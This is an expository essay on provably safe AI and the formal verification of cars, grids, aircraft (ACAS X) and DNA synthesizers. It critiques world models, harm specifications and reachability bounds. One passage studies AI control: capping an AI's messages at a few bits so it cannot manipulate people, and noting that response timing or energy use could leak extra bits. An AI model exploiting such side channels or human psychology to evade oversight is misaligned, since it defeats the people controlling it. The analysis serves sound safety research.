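where s is the concentration of the substance it acts on, V is its top speed and K is a constant. Biochemists often measure K with purified enzyme in a dilute solution. If both K and s are 0.1, the enzyme runs at half its top speed. Inside a cell, other molecules crowd the enzyme and compete for it. If they raise the effective K to 0.4, it runs at a fifth of its top speed. The laboratory figure was correct, but for a different setting.

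In 2020 Derek Macklin and colleagues at Stanford published a model of the bacterium *E. coli* that combined more than 19,000 parameter values from decades of work in many laboratories. The values were not consistent with each other. For example, ribosomes and the enzymes that copy DNA into RNA, working at their reported rates, could not produce enough protein and RNA for the cell to grow as fast as it does. Building the model exposed conflicts that nobody had found by checking the measurements one at a time, but a consistent model could still contain wrong values.

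Differences between species can make animal tests dangerously misleading. In 2006, six healthy men in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six became critically ill but survived. Researchers later traced the difference to certain immune cells that carry the antibody's target on their surface in humans but not in monkeys.

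Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone, so people have to infer them from data and allow for uncertainty. Viruses also mutate, so a proof about one sequence doesn't cover its descendants unless the model includes every change they could undergo.

### Often right and never wrong

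Ammann replies that safety doesn't require the precision Dickson asks for, while conceding that predicting how many times a patient will cough would take an impossible simulation. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that no protein it encodes can get it into a human cell. This would mean modelling each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do and may include things it can't. Ammann accepts that it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

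This changes the problem a great deal, because it requires modelling pairs of molecules over a moment instead of a body over several years. Ammann says that it is still beyond current capabilities. The property is also narrower than "harmless", since a virus that cannot enter human cells might still destroy crops, and a toxin does its damage without infecting anyone. Checking proteins in pairs could also miss effects that require several to act together, and surface proteins differ somewhat from person to person.

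AI might seem to have solved the hardest part already. In a blind test in 2020, the program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them, and its developers later shared a Nobel Prize. But a prediction that is often right is different from a bound that is never wrong. Let y(x) be the true strength with which a pair of proteins x binds. A good predictor f satisfies

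f(x) ≈ y(x) for most x,

where "most" refers to pairs like those in the test. A sound bound g satisfies

g(x) ≥ y(x) for every x.

The bound can support a proof even if it is far too high for most pairs, because it is never too low. A nearly perfect predictor is still sometimes wrong, so it may not support a proof, particularly if an adversary can choose x.

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found large errors in about a tenth of the predictions made with the highest reported confidence. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. Even a much more accurate predictor would not be enough for Ammann's scheme. Suppose a virus has 10 proteins, human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, and a predictor gives the right answer for 99.9 per cent of pairs. About 30 of the 30,000 answers will be wrong. If they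 are all false alarms, the scheme rejects some harmless sequences, but a single false negative can let a dangerous one through.

No one has a method for deriving a guaranteed upper limit on binding from the physics of proteins without making the limit so high that nearly everything would be rejected. Laboratory measurements could supply a limit with a known margin of error for particular, well-studied pairs, but not for a protein that nobody has made yet.

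### People in the world model

Most machines that matter also interact with people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose instead specifying a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring a proof that covers all of them.

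Suppose a car takes 0.5 seconds to begin braking, and a pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s is standing 1.5 m from its path. The pedestrian could be in front of the car by the time the brakes act. If the car must have stopped by the time anyone could step into its path, the only speed that satisfies the specification is zero. A designer who wants the car to move has to rule out some pedestrian movements, for instance by assuming that people on the pavement don't leap into the road. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which observation has to support. Behaviour can also change in response to the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier tests.

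Crowds can be easier than individuals. Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits problems such as running an electrical grid, and suits problems that depend on one person's actions much less, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths them out. If a million households each draw between 0 and 10 kilowatts, independently of one another, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that average demand exceeds its expected value by 0.05 kilowatts or more to

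e^(−2 × 1,000,000 × 0.05² / 10²) = e^(−50),

or about 2 × 10⁻²². This requires no psychology at all, but it does require independence. When the penalty shoot-out between England and West Germany ended in the 1990 World Cup semi-final, demand on the British grid jumped by about 2,800 megawatts, largely because people got up and put the kettle on together. Grid operators plan for television schedules, so they can handle this. An AI system that talks to millions of people could create the same kind of coordination without a schedule.

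Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems so capable that direct contact with them may be unsafe, because they might model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had studied program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work would be covered if such systems were used only where people can formally verify the results.

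Ammann had already given part of an answer in the post, arguing that specifications can be narrow and tied to a context because they only need to mark which states of a particular system are acceptable. For a grid, this might mean limits on voltage and frequency. She also says that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, since natural language is too open to specify. Dickson had reached the same conclusion about misinformation, noting that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context and that a chatbot's developer cannot know where an answer will end up.

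For the systems that remain, the post proposes restricting what the AI can communicate. If the AI must supply a solution together with a proof that no other solution meets the specification, it can choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where many solutions are acceptable, a looser version limits the information conveyed by the choice between them. For example, picking one of 1,024 acceptable bridge designs can convey up to 10 bits. Another commenter worked out that this relies on people being psychologically safe from any message shorter than some number of bits N, and on nobody using the system often enough to exceed N bits in total. Nobody knows a good value for N, as that commenter admitted, and response times or energy use could carry extra bits.

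Counting bits avoids the need to model a mind, but it ignores what the bits mean. Twenty uses, at one bit each, allow only about a million different messages, which is far too little information to write a persuasive essay. Yet a single bit can do harm if it answers whether to launch a missile. The scheme therefore protects people from manipulation through the form of an answer, but they still need some other reason to trust the specification that the answer satisfies.

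A programmer commenting on Dickson's essay gave a version of the problem that involves only software. Proof-carrying code can show that a program never overruns its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. A harder requirement is that the program never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown fault in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Proving this would require the code of every system the program might contact and a specification of faults that nobody has found. The programmer argued that proving a piece of DNA poses no threat is the same kind of problem but much harder, because software at least has exact rules.

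The analogy is good, and it also suggests why narrow specifications help. A designer could restrict the program to ten fixed requests to one server and test those thoroughly, or give it no network connection. These restrictions make the problem manageable by limiting or removing contact with the unknown system, so the designer doesn't need to understand that system better. This approach works for an AI that only sets voltages, but an AI tutor or negotiator cannot do its job without influencing people.

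In a comment on the same post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of how they try to persuade people, but it applies less to the DNA synthesizer, where properly enforcing a narrow list would address part of a grave danger.

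### What counts as harm

Even a complete model of bodies and minds would not settle which outcomes are harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of formal definition of harm. Under a counterfactual definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it, while under a causal definition it only has to be a cause of the harm. Suppose a company makes a toxin for a poisoner, and a rival would have made it if the company had refused. The company did no harm under the counterfactual definition, because the victim would have been no better off if it had refused, but it can still be responsible under the causal one. Whoever writes a specification for a synthesizer has to choose between these definitions. Both depend on a causal model, so an error in the world model can become an error in the specification.

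Deciding whether an event caused harm can also be slow. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which gives a formal causal definition of harm, proves that the time needed is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables, but predicts little trouble in practice because many cases involve only a few. That prediction is reasonable for a medical decision with five relevant facts, but less so for a sequence that might affect an ecosystem.

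A designer can replace harm with a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of people admitted to hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm closely in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a powerful system optimizes for the proxy. Admissions could fall because people are healthier or because hospitals have closed. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for, so those approaches face the same difficulty.

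### Young's incompleteness theorem for harm

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the difficulty is permanent, because any specification of an external concept like harm must be incomplete. The paper is a short overview of ongoing work and states the central theorem without a full proof. The truth about harm is a random variable O, and the specification is another, here called S. The natural reading is that O records whether a randomly chosen case is really harmful and S records the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain O is before anyone looks at S. The mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty S removes:

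I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S),

where H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains. Young's claim is that if H(O) is greater than zero, then

I(O;S) < H(O).

By the equation above, this says that H(O|S) is greater than zero, so the specification always leaves some doubt about what is harmful.

The theorem fails as stated. Let O record whether an order contains a sequence from a published list, and suppose that half of all orders do. H(O) is then one bit. A program that checks the list gives a verdict S that always equals O, so I(O;S) is also one bit and no information is lost. A positive H(O) only shows that the answer varies from case to case. Young treats it as a sign that a concept is ambiguous or depends on context, but a fair coin toss also has an entropy of one bit, and its result is unambiguous.

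Young derives the inequality from the data processing inequality and from the fact that harm is external to the AI. Suppose the specification can depend on the truth about harm only through some body of data D, such as medical records or people's opinions. The data processing inequality then gives

I(O;S) ≤ I(O;D) ≤ H(O).

Both signs allow equality, so this doesn't show that anything must be lost. To get a strict inequality, Young needs to add that the data leave some cases open, that is, H(O|D) > 0. Then I(O;D) = H(O) − H(O|D) is less than H(O), and the theorem follows. But the new premise already contains most of the conclusion, since it means that nobody has enough information to settle every case.

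That premise is very plausible for harm. Doctors disagree about whether some treatments do more harm than good, and no one knows the long-term effects of a molecule that nobody has made. Young proposes large studies of how often people disagree about ethical cases, which could provide evidence for the premise. So the repaired argument probably applies to harm in general, but it does not apply to a list and may not apply to a limit such as "the patient receives no more than 5 milligrams an hour".

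An incomplete specification can also be safe. Suppose 10 of every 100 possible orders are harmful. Rule A refuses 30 orders, including all 10 harmful ones. Rule B refuses nine of the harmful orders and nothing else. Young suggests measuring a system's alignment by I(O;S)/H(O), which reflects how closely its verdicts match the truth. Rule A scores about 0.41 and rule B about 0.83, although only rule B lets a harmful order through, because the ratio does not distinguish needless refusals from missed dangers. Someone trying to prove safety can accept many needless refusals, and Ammann's test for viruses would produce many.

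*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a specified objective must carry about the true one before pursuing it gives good results. The bound rises with the quality of the result required. However, the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so a designer who knows how bad one outcome is learns nothing about the others. Real harms are more predictable, since a slight variant of a poison is usually also a poison. Designers can use such patterns, so they may need much less information in practice than the theorem suggests.

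Young recommends hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which would hold even if the software misjudged what would cause harm. This is good advice for a robot arm, because a weak enough arm cannot crush anyone, but it helps much less with a DNA synthesizer. A virus copies itself, so limiting how much DNA the machine can make would not limit the damage.

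## Imperfect measurements and models that give bounds instead of predictions

Hardware limits on a robot arm work even if nobody can predict how it will move. Setting limits instead of making predictions is also the main reply to the third limitation in Dickson's essay. Dickson argues that even perfect laws of nature would be of little use without detailed data about the starting state of the world, because calculating a later state from a law requires knowing the earlier one.

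Dickson's example is the human brain. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment about a millionth the size of a whole brain, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes, and people would still have to correct the software's mistakes by hand. Dickson also complains that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss starting conditions only in a footnote and propose no way to obtain the data.

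### How fast small errors grow

In some systems, better measurements help surprisingly little. A system is chaotic if two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different results. While the difference d between them is still small, it grows on average as

d(t) = d₀e^(kt),

where d₀ is the difference at the start and k is the rate of growth. Suppose that k is 1 per second and that someone measures a position to within 1 mm. The error reaches 1 m after 6.9 seconds. A measurement a million times finer, to within a nanometre, adds only 13.8 seconds, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Predicting the position to within 1 m a full minute ahead would require a starting error of about 9 × 10⁻²⁷ m, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

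How serious the problem is depends on k. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but an error takes around five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A braking car isn't chaotic. If it is travelling at 20 m/s, an error of 0.1 m/s in its measured speed changes the stopping distance given by the stopping formula by only about 0.3 m. Repeated measurement also helps. If k is 1 per second and a sensor takes a reading every tenth of a second, an error grows by only about 11 per cent between readings. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest when someone has to predict a chaotic system far ahead from a single measurement.

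Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry about chaos by arguing that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. They infer that if the world is predictable enough for those plans, people can also build accurate enough world models. This inference is weak because an AI system can adjust its plan as it goes and needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can turn into a formal model.

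### Limits that hold without a prediction

A better reply is that a proof doesn't have to predict anything. The weight on a spring in Omohundro's example can never swing further than its energy allows, and this limit tolerates measurement errors well. Suppose the weight is 1 kg and the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre. Someone measures the weight at 10 cm from its resting position, give or take 1 cm, and at rest, give or take 0.1 m/s. Its energy is then at most

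½ × 1 × 0.1² + ½ × 100 × 0.11² = 0.61 joules,

so it can never be more than √(2 × 0.61/100) metres, or about 11 cm, from its resting position. If the true stiffness is 101 instead of 100, a prediction of the weight's position will be wrong by half a swing after about a minute. The 11 cm limit still holds, because a stiffer spring only makes the swing slightly smaller.

Chaotic systems can have such limits too. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, is a standard example of chaos. Suppose each rod is 0.5 m long, with equal weights at the ends, and someone releases the pendulum from rest with both rods horizontal. Nobody can predict for long where the lower weight will be. But the upper weight can fall at most 0.5 m and the lower one at most 1 m. Even if all the energy from both falls went into one weight and none was lost to friction, that weight would move at only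 √(2 × 9.81 × 1.5), or about 5.4 m/s, so neither weight can ever go faster than that.

Limits like these are invariants, and barrier certificates are a general way of using them. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes a barrier certificate as a function of the system's state that can never go from negative to positive as the system evolves. If the function is negative in every possible starting state and positive in every dangerous one, the system never reaches danger. The proof of the braking theorem used the function x + u²/(2b) − d, where x is the distance covered, u is the speed and d is the distance to the obstacle. Finding such a function is often the hard part, especially if the safe and dangerous states lie close together or have complicated boundaries.

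Nora Ammann defends this approach against Dickson in her 2025 post. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, she points out, can be accurate without being exact. Suppose that an AI system controls the heater in a tank of liquid. The liquid's average temperature T follows

C·T′ = P − h(T − A),

where T′ is the rate at which T changes, C is the heat needed to warm the tank by one degree, P is the heater's power, A is the room temperature and h measures how easily heat escapes. With made-up figures, assume that P is never above 500 watts, h is never below 25 watts per degree and A is never above 25 °C. At 45 °C, the tank loses at least 25 × 20 = 500 watts, so it can't get any hotter. If it starts below 45 °C, it stays there forever.

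The proof doesn't need the value of C, and a thermometer that may be wrong by two degrees is good enough if it reads 40. The proof also makes no assumption about how the AI chooses the power. The limit holds even if the AI is faulty or trying to overheat the tank, as long as the heater can't deliver more than 500 watts. A commenter on Dickson's essay doubted that anything as neat as conserved energy exists for large neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but answered that people can constrain them and prove that they stay within those constraints. This works for the tank because the AI can only set the power.

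The model of the tank is a sound overapproximation that leaves the heater's power open instead of assigning probabilities to it. Assuming that every setting between 0 and 500 watts is equally likely would mean claiming, probably without any evidence, that the heater runs above 400 watts a fifth of the time. Leaving the power open avoids that claim, but the proof then has to work for every value. Ammann wants models to combine the two approaches, using imprecise probability. For instance, a designer who knows only that the chance of a power cut on a given day is between 0.1 and 1 per cent would have to prove the system safe enough for the whole range.

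### Pushing a set of states forward

When nobody can find a suitable invariant, a computer can track the system's reachable set. At time t, this set contains every state the system could be in, given any allowed starting state and any allowed disturbance. Suppose a warehouse cart starts between 0 and 0.2 m along a track and its speed may vary between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. After one second it is between 0.9 and 1.3 m along, and after ten seconds between 9 and 11.2 m. If the track ends at 12 m, the cart can't run off it within ten seconds, however its speed varies within that range.

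Althoff and colleagues explain that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state. Programs therefore usually compute a larger set that certainly contains the reachable one. Let Sₙ be the computed set after n steps. The method is sound if

every state that the system can reach from Sₙ in one step lies in Sₙ₊₁.

If the true starting state is in S₀, the true state is next in S₁, then in S₂, and so on. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the system is safe over the period the computation covers. If one of them does, the result is inconclusive, because the dangerous state may be one that the program added and the system cannot reach.

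Sensor readings can shrink the sets again. If a reading shows that the cart is between 10 and 10.2 m along after ten seconds, the program can discard the rest of the interval from 9 to 11.2 m. Althoff and colleagues describe methods that alternate between projecting the set forward in time and shrinking it with new readings. Each reading needs only a guaranteed limit on its error, so the starting data can be quite imprecise.

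### Why computed sets swell

Some of the growth in a computed set reflects a real increase in uncertainty, as with the cart's position, but much of it can come from how the program stores the set.

If we plot the position of the weight on the spring on one axis and a tenth of its speed on the other, its state moves around a circle once per full swing. The measurement errors make the starting set a square 2 cm wide, which turns as it goes around and is back where it started after one swing. If the program can store only upright boxes, it has to put one around the tilted square after each step and treat every state in that box as possible in the next step. With eight steps per swing, the box becomes √2 times as wide at each step, so after one swing it is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as it should be, or 32 cm. Smaller steps make the final box even wider. With 360 steps, it ends up about 480 times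 as wide as it should be, or 9.6 m, although the weight never goes more than about 11 cm from its resting position.

This is called the wrapping effect. The program can reduce it by using shapes that it can rotate exactly, but describing these shapes takes more data as disturbances accumulate. Eventually the program has to simplify them, and the swelling starts again. For linear systems with fixed laws, such as the weight on the spring, the program can avoid the effect entirely by tracking the starting set and the accumulated disturbances separately and adding them only at the end. It then never has to simplify the sets it pushes forward. Althoff and colleagues also describe ways to handle linear systems with more than 1,000 variables.

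Most real machines are nonlinear, and Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues write in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that no algorithm for such systems avoids the wrapping effect. Users have to limit it by careful tuning. One good method describes the later state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error, which keeps much of the information that a box loses. By 2001, researchers had used it to compute guaranteed bounds on the paths of asteroids. Machines that switch between modes are harder to analyze. A car, for example, may change gear at many different moments, and each creates another set of states to follow. Merging the sets reduces computation but brings the wrapping effect back.

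In a chaotic system the true reachable set grows as well, and no algorithm can prevent that. Dickson was therefore right to expect guarantees over short periods in many cases. Ammann replies that a short period can be enough if the proof shows that the system can still return to safety at the end of it. For example, if there is a proof at every moment that a car can still stop in the clear road ahead, these short proofs add up to a guarantee for the whole journey. This approach helps much less with an aeroplane in mid-flight, which can't just stop, and not at all with a virus that someone has already released.

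### What a looser bound costs

The braking theorem needs only a lower limit on how hard the car brakes. If the deceleration may be anything from 2 to 8 m/s², the proof has to work for 2, even if the road is usually dry. At 20 m/s and with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the car then needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 2) = 110 m

instead of 35 m. With only 35 m of clear road, its speed v has to satisfy 0.5v + v²/4 < 35, which means staying below about 10.9 m/s. The table gives the results for other limits.

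| Weakest braking the model allows | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Speed limit with 35 m of clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 35 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | 14.9 m/s (53 km/h) |
| 2 m/s² | 110 m | 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² | 210 m | 7.9 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 0 | No distance is enough | The car may not move |

The model in the last row, which allows for the brakes not working at all, is the most certain to be true, but it rules out driving. A model has to be loose enough to be true and tight enough to permit useful action, and a model that is both may not exist. On ice, a car may brake at only about 1 m/s², so a model that assumes at least 2 m/s² is false there. The designer can limit the car to 28 km/h all year, keep it from driving in freezing weather, or add a sensor that detects ice. The sensor allows the highest speeds, but the proof then depends on the sensor working.

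In this example, measurement error lowers the safe speed much less than uncertainty about the brakes does. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by 1 m and its speed reading by 0.1 m/s. To be safe, it has to assume 34 m of clear road and a speed 0.1 m/s above the reading. With braking of at least 2 m/s², this lowers the speed limit from 10.9 to 10.6 m/s. Not knowing whether the brakes will give 2 or 8 m/s² lowers it from 20 to 10.9 m/s. For a car, then, Dickson's third limitation is minor, and it is harder to determine which braking figures are true.

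A provably safe robot can be faster than one that follows general safety standards. Althoff and colleagues report that an office robot using reachable sets to keep clear of people reached its goal about 1.4 to 3.5 times faster than when it followed two international safety standards. This is probably because a standard has to be safe in many different situations, while the robot could calculate what the people near it might do in the next moment. The comparison was with other cautious rules, not with a robot whose safety didn't have to be proved.

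### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that by adding a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." He thinks the real difficulty is showing that the model matches reality, which is complicated and partly unknown. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why each thing would or wouldn't be a problem.

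He is right that a proof moves the problem, but the new problem can be easier. For the car, the proof replaces the question of whether it will ever hit a stationary obstacle with the question of whether it ever reacts too slowly or brakes at less than 2 m/s², which can be tested on a track without waiting for crashes. For a DNA synthesizer that must never make anything harmful, the new question is whether the model includes every way a sequence could do harm, which is about as hard to answer as the old one. Listing threats directly isn't really an alternative to a proof, because a designer who does it well will think of ice and worn brakes, and can then have the proof assume a minimum braking rate low enough to cover both.

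Engineers already compute useful bounds for robots and parts of power grids. Hatfield-Dodds, who has a bet against the approach, therefore made too general a statement when he commented on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being too loose to be useful. The engineers' bounds are sound relative to a model, however, and the model still needs evidence. Althoff and colleagues describe conformance checking, which tests whether a model includes every recorded behaviour of the real system. Suppose that in 10,000 recorded stops, a car braked at less than 4 m/s² in 300, at less than 2 in five and at less than 1 in none. If three models assume that the car always brakes at a minimum of 4, 2 or 1 m/s², only the last one passes, and the next stop might still fall below its minimum.

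Hatfield-Dodds's objection is stronger for open settings, where nobody can list everything that might happen. Ammann quotes a similar objection from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who argued that proving safety in an open world would require knowing exactly how uncertain to be, which is impossible. Using a range of values avoids the need for exact probabilities, but the range still has to include the true value. Ammann concedes much of this, since she recommends the approach for fields that have solid science and aren't dominated by chaos. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she adds that a world model at least lets other people inspect its assumptions.

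Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That would be true of a strong guarantee, but a conditional one needs a monitor because the proof can't establish whether its conditions still hold.

His criticism misses one advantage that a bound has over a detailed model. A lower limit on braking covers water, ice, worn pads, wet leaves and causes nobody has thought of, as long as the car still slows by at least that much. The designer doesn't have to add variables to the model after each new kind of accident. But someone has to know which quantity to bound. A limit on braking doesn't protect against a tree that falls onto the road just in front of the car, because the theorem assumes that the obstacle was there when the car began to react. Hatfield-Dodds mentions RNA recently discovered in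 the human gut whose function is unknown. Biologists can't put a safe limit on its effects until they know what some of those effects are.

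## Proofs about vehicles, aircraft and other controlled machines

Formal verification of cyber-physical systems has done best with cars, trains and aircraft, partly because engineers know what makes these machines safe and can measure it. They know that a car's safety depends on its brakes, for example, and can test how well the brakes work, whereas biologists may not know which effects of an RNA molecule to limit.

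Many of these proofs describe the machine as a hybrid system, a model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. A car's computer might decide ten times a second whether to brake, and between decisions the car moves smoothly. André Platzer's *Logic and Compositional Verification of Hybrid Systems* describes the motion by differential equations and the decisions by sudden changes of state. Platzer, a computer scientist, developed differential dynamic logic to prove theorems about such models. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers have used the logic to verify models of cars, aircraft, trains and surgical robots.

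### When a car may still accelerate

The stopping formula covers a single emergency, in which the car never speeds up. A computer driving the car must also check, at every decision, whether it is still safe to accelerate.

Let x be the car's position, v its speed and m the position of a stationary obstacle. The controller makes a decision at least every e seconds. It can brake at b or, if a condition C holds, accelerate at A. In differential dynamic logic, the safety theorem is

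v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [(((?C; a := A) ∪ a := −b); move)*] x ≤ m.

The part before the arrow is the assumption that the car starts with room to stop. The square brackets contain a small program, and the formula means that x ≤ m after every possible run of it. In each round, the controller either tests C and sets the acceleration a to A, or sets a to −b. "Move" means that the car then follows x′ = v and v′ = a for at most e seconds, without rolling backwards. The star allows any number of rounds.

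The proof uses the starting assumption as an invariant:

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

If this holds, the car has not passed the obstacle, because v² is never negative and so m − x can't be negative either. The remaining step is to show that neither choice can make the invariant false.

While the car brakes, v² falls at the rate 2bv. The remaining distance shrinks at the rate v, so the right-hand side also falls at 2bv. The difference between the two sides therefore stays the same, and the invariant still holds when the car comes to rest.

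If the car accelerates for e seconds, its speed rises to v + Ae and it covers ev + Ae²/2. For the invariant to hold afterwards, we need

(v + Ae)² ≤ 2b(m − x − ev − Ae²/2).

Dividing by 2b and rearranging gives the condition C:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev) ≤ m − x.

If the controller makes its next decision early, or the car accelerates more gently than A, the car gains less speed and covers less ground, so the invariant also holds.

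With v = 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the braking distance is 25 m and the other term is about 2.5 m, so the car may accelerate only if it has at least about 27.5 m left. If the controller decides every half second instead, the car needs 37.8 m.

The theorem covers only runs that the model allows, so a badly written model can make it true even if the real car is unsafe. If the model had no option to brake, the program would have no permitted next step once C failed, and x ≤ m would hold in every state it could reach. A real car would keep moving and hit the obstacle. Including the option to brake avoids this, because the controller then always has a permitted choice.

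### What the braking proof takes for granted

The theorem depends on these physical assumptions:

- The brakes can always slow the car by at least b, and they act immediately.
- The car never accelerates by more than A, even downhill.
- The controller makes a decision at least every e seconds, and deciding takes no time.
- The controller knows the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle exactly.
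- The obstacle doesn't move towards the car, and no new obstacle appears within the stopping distance.
- The car travels in a straight line.
- The car has enough room to stop at the start.

A designer can weaken several of these assumptions by requiring more distance. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car may keep accelerating for 0.3 seconds after a decision instead of 0.1, and the required distance rises to 32.6 m. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces braking by about 0.5 m/s² and increases acceleration by the same amount, so the car needs about 29 m. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a similar allowance in its condition for when a train may accelerate, and its proof has the same two cases, accelerating and braking. But the designer still needs evidence for each new figure, and extra distance doesn't help if the sensors miss the obstacle entirely.

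### What undecidability rules out

No program can find the invariant for every hybrid system, because the safety of hybrid systems is undecidable in general.

No method can decide whether every hybrid system is safe, because a hybrid system can imitate a computer. A continuous variable can store a whole number n as 1/2ⁿ, so that halving the variable adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. Two such variables, with suitable rules for changing them, are enough to run any program. A method that could decide the safety of every hybrid system could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. However, the construction requires perfect precision. Storing 100 this way takes a variable accurate to about 10⁻³⁰, which no physical machine has.

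Despite undecidability, people can still prove that particular machines are safe, as the braking proof shows. Once someone supplies the invariant for that car, the remaining question is about inequalities between real numbers, and the logician Alfred Tarski found a method that can answer every such question. Searching for invariants is less reliable. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) notes that the automatic search in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, "may fail in practice".

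Computing time is often the more immediate problem. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) used the prover's successor, KeYmaera X, to prove seven theorems about aircraft. The simplest took 163 proof steps and 18 seconds to check, and the longest took 3,402 steps and about half an hour. Much of that time went on arithmetic that is decidable in principle, though they often had to simplify it by hand first.

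### ACAS X

ACAS X is a much harder case than the braking car, because it involves two pilots and its designers did not build it to be easy to verify. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. Both systems tell a pilot to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

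ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of scores, which a computer calculated from estimates of how aircraft usually move. The scores are meant to make near collisions unlikely without disturbing pilots more than necessary. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the development team to prove, for each piece of advice, which positions and speeds of the two aircraft make it safe to follow. They then compared these safe regions with the table, but did not try to prove the table itself correct.

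The ACAS X model assumes that the pilot begins to follow the advice within five seconds and accelerates vertically at no less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration. For advice that strengthens an earlier instruction, it assumes a response within three seconds and at least a third of gravitational acceleration. The model assumes that the pilot doesn't turn and that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, which excludes intruders that are following their own collision-avoidance advice. It also assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft.

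Pilots do not always follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The ACAS X theorem would not have applied to that flight, because its model assumes that pilots follow the advice.

Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. With a pilot delay of three seconds, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3 per cent), which are points where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes points where no available advice was provably safe, so it is not a success rate. The points are also closer together in dangerous situations, and many of them rarely occur, so 2.3 per cent is not the chance of bad advice in flight.

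*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes one counterexample in detail. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away horizontally and 600 feet higher is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The horizontal distance between them is shrinking by 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the climbing aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder. But ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. If the climbing aircraft's pilot levels off at the assumed rate, the aircraft gains only about 68 feet, while the intruder descends to 100 feet above the first aircraft's starting height, so they pass about 32 feet apart.

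A very similar counterexample in the earlier paper led the developers to improve how the system estimates horizontal timing. Simulation tests had independently revealed the behaviour in the 2016 example, but the proof provided an exact standard that a computer could use to check hundreds of billions of cases.

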